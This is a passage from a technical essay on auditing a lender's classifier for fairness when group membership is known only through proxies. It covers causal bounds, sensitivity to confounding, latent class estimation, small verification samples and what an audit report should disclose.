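The interval for race is narrow because the causal graph contains no causal path from race to the score, so the entire observed difference has to be spurious. Zhang and Bareinboim's earlier graph for COMPAS had an arrow from race to prior convictions, which would have allowed part of the difference to be indirect. For age, where the graph allows direct, indirect and spurious parts, the interval for the spurious part is 58 points wide.

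These intervals also mean something different from sharp bounds, because the prior probabilities determine how much weight each possibility gets where the data can't distinguish between them. In the lending example, suppose the auditor considers every possible number of group 1 approvals equally likely at each value of S. Her 95% interval for the gap is then −7 to 39 points, while the sharp range is −13.3 to 45. The values her interval leaves out are still consistent with the data, and collecting more data of the same kind would not bring them back. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest sampled values to approximate the worst case, which seems better suited to an audit.

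Their measures apply to all defendants, not only to those with a particular true outcome, so they are not counterfactual error rates. The algorithm can handle any counterfactual probability, so it could in principle condition on the true outcome, but that would add a variable and more hidden states.

### How much confounding would change the answer?

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The earlier applicant earned $42,000, and the lender required $45,000. Assuming no hidden common cause, she would have earned $52,000 in group 0. If a hidden common cause accounts for $4,000 of that $10,000 difference, she would have earned $48,000, which is still enough to qualify, so her group still caused the refusal. The conclusion changes only if the common cause accounts for more than $7,000. Someone who knows the local labour market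 can then judge whether an effect that large is plausible.

*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for predictors designed to be counterfactually fair. Its method has four steps.

1. Fit causal equations that assume no hidden common causes, and train a predictor on the leftover terms, such as U in the income equation.
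2. Fit the same equations again, but let the leftover terms of different features be correlated, up to a limit p.
3. Use the second set of equations to work out each person's features in the other group, and give those features to the predictor.
4. Average the squared change in the predictions, and find the correlations within the limit that make this average largest.

The resulting curve shows the worst-case unfairness for each p. For two features, a series of simple calculations is enough. For more, the method searches over whole tables of correlations, because the worst case does not always have every correlation at its limit.

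Kilbertus and colleagues tested this on predictions of law students' first-year grades and of the health of staff in Britain's National Health Service, with race as the protected attribute. Worst-case unfairness generally rose with p, but stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one of which used race. This comparison offers only limited reassurance because, for the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change if a person's race were different.

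The limit p also excludes the confounding that matters most for the lender, which comes from common causes of group and income. The division between indirect and spurious parts depends on these causes, but p covers only common causes of two features, such as income and savings. Common causes of group and income would need a separate limit.

### Solving both problems together

When the protected attribute is hidden and the causal model is uncertain, an auditor who estimates group membership first and then calculates causal bounds as if it were recorded can exclude possible answers. If the auditor instead treats the two problems separately and combines the worst cases, the bounds can be too wide and contain impossible answers.

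We can show both errors with the earlier lender, which approves exactly the people with high incomes, who are also the people who would repay. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, and 80 in group 0 and 50 in group 1 have high incomes. This time, we also allow for a hidden common cause of group and income. Because of it, if group 0's members had been in group 1, the share with high incomes could have been up to 10 percentage points above or below the 50% among group 1's actual members.

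| What the auditor does | Range for the indirect part, in points |
|---|---|
| Knows everyone's group and assumes no common cause | −62.5 to −37.5 |
| Knows everyone's group and allows the common cause | −75 to −25 |
| Doesn't know group, and bounds each group's incomes separately | −100 to 0 |
| Doesn't know group, and solves for everything together | −80 to 0 |

If group is hidden, the auditor sees only that 130 of the 200 applicants have high incomes, so each group could have anywhere from 30 to 100 of them. An indirect part of −100 would require high incomes to be scarce in both groups, but if group 0 has only 30, group 1 must have 100. The separate calculation leaves out this constraint, so its range is too wide. The range in the second row is too narrow. Even if an auditor correctly guessed that the groups have 80 and 50 high-income applicants, she would report −75 to −25 without any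 evidence against −80 or 0.

A joint calculation would find the smallest and largest values of the measure over every distribution of group, proxies, actual and counterfactual incomes, repayment and decisions that fits both datasets and the causal graph. We know of no published method that does this for counterfactual error rates. Kallus and colleagues and Ramineni and colleagues allow for a hidden attribute but don't split the gap by cause, while Rho and colleagues and Kilbertus and colleagues assume that the attribute is recorded. The calculation would be hard with many variables, because the independences in a causal graph make the constraints nonlinear.

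When the lender is blind, there is no direct part, so the ordinary range of −13.3 to 45 points applies to the sum of the indirect and spurious parts. The auditor needs the joint calculation only to separate the two.

### Are wide ranges useless?

A range from −13.3 to 45 points can't show that this lender treats group 1 worse, and a regulator might object that it can't support any decision. But a single estimate from the same data is more precise only because of an added assumption, and the table shows how much precision each assumption adds.

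| What the auditor knows or assumes | Gap, group 0 minus group 1 |
|---|---|
| No proxy, only that 400 of the 1,000 would-be repayers belong to group 1 | −46.7 to 70 |
| Group shares at each value of S among all applicants | −26.8 to 60 |
| Group shares at each value of S among would-be repayers | −13.3 to 45 |
| The same shares at each combination of S and Z | −13.3 to 40 |
| Group shares by S among would-be repayers, and the signs of the two covariances | 10 to 20 |
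| The same shares, and S unrelated to approval within each group | 20 |

Someone who rejects the assumption in the last row can still accept the result in the row above it. If she rejects that too, the remaining evidence does not establish a gap against group 1. Kallus and colleagues similarly argue that a wide range is a warning against drawing conclusions from weak data, and that a range that excludes zero is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on further untestable assumptions.

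The range also shows which additional data are worth collecting. A second proxy like Z would narrow it by only 5 points. If someone asked 200 randomly chosen would-be repayers which group they belong to, and nearly all of them answered, the resulting estimate would have a margin of about 13 points either way, less than half the width of the best assumption-free range.

The objection is right that a lender could choose weak proxies, obtain a range that includes zero and present it as evidence that there is no gap. But the range of −13.3 to 45 includes both zero and a gap of 40 points against group 1.

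## Checking the assumptions and reporting the result

An auditor who reports a 20-point gap instead of a range from −13.3 to 45 points is relying on assumptions about her proxies. As with the bounds, a positive gap means group 1 does worse. Some false assumptions lead to impossible results, but many lead to a wrong number that looks plausible.

### Impossible estimates

The three-view calculation recovers each group's approval rate from the decision, the reviewer's guess S and the first name Z, provided the three are independent within each group. Suppose the lender favors names with Z=1 and approves people who have them 20 points more often than others in the same group. The true positive rates are still 60% and 80%. Among would-be repayers, the auditor sees approval rates of 63% for S=1 and 77% for S=0, but 75% for Z=1 and 70% for Z=0. She also sees that S=1 and Z=1 tend to occur together.

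A single hidden attribute can't produce this pattern. If S=1 and Z=1 are both more common in the same group, they should either both be associated with lower approval or both with higher approval. The eigenvalues should be the reviewer's rates of S=1 in the two groups, but they are complex numbers, 0.31 ± 0.48i.

Estimates can also be real numbers outside the range from 0 to 1. If the lender's approval rate is 50 percentage points lower for people with Z=1 than for others in the same group, the estimated rates of Z=1 are 106% and −3%.

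*Tensors of Nonnegative Rank Two* (2013) proves exactly which tables of frequencies one hidden yes-or-no attribute can produce. For three yes-or-no views, each pair must be associated in the same direction at both values of the third view, and the three directions must be compatible. In the 106% example, people with S=1 get fewer loans overall but more loans than others with the same kind of name.

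Impossible estimates can also arise by chance. If the true gap is 5 points and the file has 1,000 would-be repayers, we calculate that about one sample in five will have incompatible directions even though every assumption holds. Many programs force each rate to be between 0 and 1, so the auditor sees exactly 0% or 100% instead of an impossible estimate. Allman, Baños Cervantes and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition*, found that such extreme estimates can be very common even when the model is correct. They are a reason to examine the proxies more closely, but they don't prove that an assumption is false.

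### Why three views leave little to test

The three-view model has seven unknowns, and the observed frequencies supply seven free numbers. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that the model is "locally nonparametric", meaning it can match any small change in those frequencies by adjusting the unknowns. The data can therefore contradict only the conditions on directions, and mild violations of the model's other assumptions usually satisfy those conditions. The conditions all hold in the earlier cases where the lender responds slightly to names or the reviewer sees them, and a larger sample would make the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

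### Adding a fourth view

Four yes-or-no views give 15 free numbers, and the model has nine unknowns, so it can fail in six further ways. Suppose the auditor adds V, the language in which applicants read the lender's website, and the lender again approves people with Z=1 less often than others in the same group, by 10 points. She can now do the calculation with different sets of three views.

| Views | Estimated gap |
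|---|---|
| Decision, S and Z | 26 points |
| Decision, Z and V | 26 points |
| Decision, S and V | 20 points |

The disagreement shows that an assumption is false, but two of the three estimates agree on the wrong answer. The auditor can't tell from the data which estimate is right, because she would see exactly the same frequencies if the lender ignored names, the true gap were 26 points, and S and V were related within each group. She has to find out whether the lender uses names, ideally by inspecting the classifier.

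This ambiguity helps to explain a result from medicine, where researchers use the same model to assess several imperfect tests for a disease. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, of which only the first two were related among people with the disease. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, accuracy and other settings. A common check compares the observed correlation of each pair of tests with the correlation implied by the fitted model. It flagged the related pair in 12.1% of datasets and the third and fourth tests, which were unrelated, in 64.9%.

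The checks were better at detecting that something was wrong, but they still missed the problem in about a quarter to a third of datasets. The 95% intervals for the related tests' disease detection rates contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, this fell to about 5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

With more than three tests, an auditor can also add correlation terms to the model and see whether the fit improves, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes. In our example, a term linking the decision to the name and a term linking S to V would improve the fit equally. The auditor should choose such terms from the causal graph and report the gap under each plausible choice.

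### Comparing estimators

For our lender, weighting by S gives 10 points and solving the equations for S gives 20. The two methods make conflicting assumptions, so this disagreement is not a sign of error.

Applying the same assumption to different proxies is more informative. If the auditor knows the group shares at each value of S, Z and V, she can solve the equations separately for each proxy. If the lender approves people 10 points less often when Z=1, her estimates are 20 points from S, 20 from V and 35 from Z. Agreement among the estimates would be reassuring only if the proxies were unlikely to fail in the same way. If all three proxies partly reflect recent immigration, and the lender treats recent immigrants differently, the estimates could agree and still be wrong.

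### What a small sample with recorded group can settle

The most direct check is to ask some applicants which group they belong to. The auditor can then measure how often S is wrong in each group, and whether S predicts approval among people in the same group.

She should measure the error rates separately for people who would repay and people who would not. Suppose the reviewer gives S=1 to 80% of would-be repayers and 60% of other applicants in group 1, and to 10% of would-be repayers and 25% of other applicants in group 0. The rates for all applicants are then 73% in group 1 and 15% in group 0. Using these rates for would-be repayers would give a gap of 24 points instead of 20.

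To estimate an error rate r to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

people from the relevant group. For the reviewer's 80% rate in group 1 and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 people. Group 1 makes up 40% of would-be repayers, so she needs answers from about 615 would-be repayers in total. Halving the margin would require four times as many.

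These answers are most useful when the lender's file is large. Suppose a lender has the same rates as ours but 100,000 would-be repayers. If the auditor estimates the gap from the 615 answers alone, her margin of error is about 7 points either way. If she uses the answers only to estimate the reviewer's error rates, then applies those rates to the whole file, her margin of error is about 2 points.

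The extra precision depends on S being unrelated to approval within each group, and 615 answers are too few to establish that very well. The margin for the difference in approval between people with S=1 and S=0 in the same group is about 10 points. A true difference of 10 points would move the estimated gap by 7 points, so an auditor with no other evidence for independence is back to a margin of about 7 points. She would need roughly 2,500 answers to cut the margin for the difference in approval to 5 points. The graph gives a better argument for independence, for instance that the reviewer worked from a photo the lender never saw.

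### Who volunteers their group

These calculations assume that the people who answer are typical of their groups. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, list several reasons for declining to answer, including privacy, fear of discrimination and a belief that the question is irrelevant. They also cite a finding that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta.

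Suppose 60% of approved applicants answer but 30% of refused ones do, perhaps because refused applicants are annoyed with the lender. Among those who answer, the approval rates are 75% for group 1 and 89% for group 0, so the gap appears to be 14 points instead of 20. The reviewer's error rates are still correct, because S is unrelated to approval within each group.

A different pattern of answers would distort the error rates. If people whose group the reviewer guessed correctly were twice as likely to answer, S would appear to equal 1 for 89% of group 1 and 5% of group 0, and the auditor would estimate a gap of 17 points.

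She can reduce these biases by choosing people at random and following up with those who don't reply, rather than relying on whoever filled in an optional box. She also knows the decision and the proxies for everyone, so she can compare people who answered with those who didn't and reweight the answers to match the file. Reweighting by decision would fully correct the first example, but reweighting can't correct for differences that the file doesn't record.

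### Carrying uncertainty into the final interval

An auditor who estimates group probabilities from a small sample and then treats them as exact will report too narrow an interval. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, propose a "dual bootstrap" to avoid this. It resamples, with replacement, both the data used to predict group and the file under audit, then refits the prediction model and recalculates the gap. Repeating this many times gives an interval.

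The table shows how often intervals from their simulation contained the true gap when the prediction model came from 100 people.

| People in the audited file | Resampling only the audited file | Resampling both |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 94% |

The usual interval becomes more misleading as the file grows, because a larger file reduces sampling error but not the uncertainty in the reviewer's error rates, which the interval leaves out. For our imagined lender with 100,000 would-be repayers, the usual interval is 19.2 to 20.8 points. Including that uncertainty widens it to about 18.2 to 21.8 points.

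With BISG, the correction usually makes little difference, because the census tables are based on millions of records. Lu and colleagues found exceptions for small groups. The uncertainty increased for multiracial people in most states but fell for American Indians and Alaska Natives, partly because the corrected method no longer assumes that a group is absent from an area when the census survey found none of its members there.

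They conclude that bias is probably a larger problem than variance for BISG, and their intervals do not account for bias. An auditor of the imagined lender who weighted by S would get a narrow interval, about 9.6 to 10.4 points, far from the true value of 20.

Small groups also widen the interval, especially when the auditor uses a proxy. With 1,000 would-be repayers, 40% of them in group 1, the margin is about 6 points if the file records group and 8 if the auditor uses S with known error rates. If only 5% are in group 1, the margins are about 14 and 26 points.

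The three-view calculation is unstable when gaps are close to zero. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen's confidence intervals assume that the groups' approval rates differ by at least some fixed amount. When the rates barely differ, some bootstrap samples will give complex numbers or swap the two groups. Discarding those samples would make the result look more certain than it is. The auditor should report how often such samples occur.

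### A study of incomplete demographic data

Even a correctly calculated percentage can mislead readers who have nothing to compare it with. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) studies this problem using audits that recommend one of several methods for making a classifier fairer.

The data came from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, for 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022. The four tasks were to predict income, employment, public health coverage and whether people had moved. Tomar compared an ordinary classifier with four attempts to improve it, and divided people by race, by sex and by both. The four tasks, 28 ways of splitting the data and five random seeds gave 560 sets of audits.

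In one set of scenarios, Tomar hid group labels at random, leaving 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 10% or none of them. In the other, a majority subgroup kept 50%, 20% or 10% of its labels, while every other subgroup kept a quarter of that share. The main baseline was a rerun of the audit with every label present and a different random seed.

| Finding | Before adding context | With context |
|---|---|---|
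| Hiding labels changed the recommended method | 37.3% of comparisons | Reruns with every label changed it in 53.8% |
| The same, with no labels at all | 60.2% | 43.7% after counting identical models once |
| Separate cut-offs for each group narrowed a race or sex gap but harmed a subgroup defined by both | 94.2% of such improvements | 61.7% among versions accurate enough to recommend, against a baseline of 55.0% |
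| Largest accuracy loss in any subgroup, beyond the overall loss | 7.6 points | Baseline of 5.6 points |
| In the harmful cases, a different subgroup became the worst off | 73.4% | Baseline of 58.4% |

Only the last finding is clearly supported. The 61.7% comes from just 256 cases, and its 95% interval includes the baseline. Separate cut-offs did lower accuracy, by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-off subgroup. Tomar concludes that they achieved fairness largely by making the classifier worse for everyone.

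We would not take this as evidence that missing labels are harmless, because Tomar hid labels only from the methods for improving the classifier. Tomar still used the full set of labels to measure fairness and choose a method, which an auditor with only proxies could not do. The reruns also used different samples of people, which makes the baseline higher than it would be if only the random seeds had changed.

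An auditor who sees the protected attribute only through proxies can simulate a lender that treats both groups equally and check what gaps she measures. With 1,000 applicants who would repay a loan and known error rates for S, about one simulation in twenty would show a gap of more than 8 points in either direction.

Tomar proposes that audits disclose nine things. Three describe the comparison: the methods considered, the rule for choosing among them, and which of them make identical predictions. Three help readers interpret it: the rerun baseline, how many labels are missing, and whether some groups lose more labels than others. The last three are the gaps for combined subgroups, the accuracy for the worst-off subgroup, and which subgroup that is. New York City already requires audits of automated hiring tools to state how many people's demographic category is unknown.

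### A reporting template

A report based on proxies also needs to explain how the auditor inferred group membership. The template below is filled in for the imagined lender with 100,000 would-be repayers. Its classifier uses income and age.

| Item | Entry for the imagined lender |
|---|---|
| Measure | Equal opportunity gap, group 0 minus group 1. We treat repayment as known; a real report would explain how the auditor estimated it for refused applicants |
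| Graph | Group affects income. Group and age share a cause. Income and age affect both approval and repayment. Any disputed arrows, with results for each version |
| Position of each proxy | S is a guess from a photo the lender never saw, and reflects only group. First name also reflects age, which the lender uses, so the auditor leaves it out |
| Assumptions | S is unrelated to approval within each group of would-be repayers. People who answered the survey are typical of their groups |
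| Estimate | 20 points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 22 that includes uncertainty about the reviewer's error rates |
| Bounds | −13 to 45 points if S may be related to approval in any way, before sampling error |
| Checks | The classifier does not use group. Of 700 would-be repayers chosen at random, 615 answered, and their approval rate matched the file's. Their answers alone give a gap of 20 points, plus or minus 7. Within groups, approval did not differ by S, plus or minus 10 points |

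The last item lists what each assumption allows the auditor to conclude. The second, third and fourth rows build on one another.

| Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The classifier does not use group, which inspection confirmed | The direct part of the gap is zero |
| The survey gives the right group shares at each value of S | The gap is between −13 and 45 points, so its direction is unknown |
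| On average, group 1 also does worse than group 0 among people with the same S. The survey found a difference of 20 points, plus or minus 10 | The gap is at least 10 points |
| S is also unrelated to approval within each group | The gap is about 20 points |
| The explanation criterion holds. It fails here, because income affects repayment | The auditor can't divide the gap between indirect and spurious parts |
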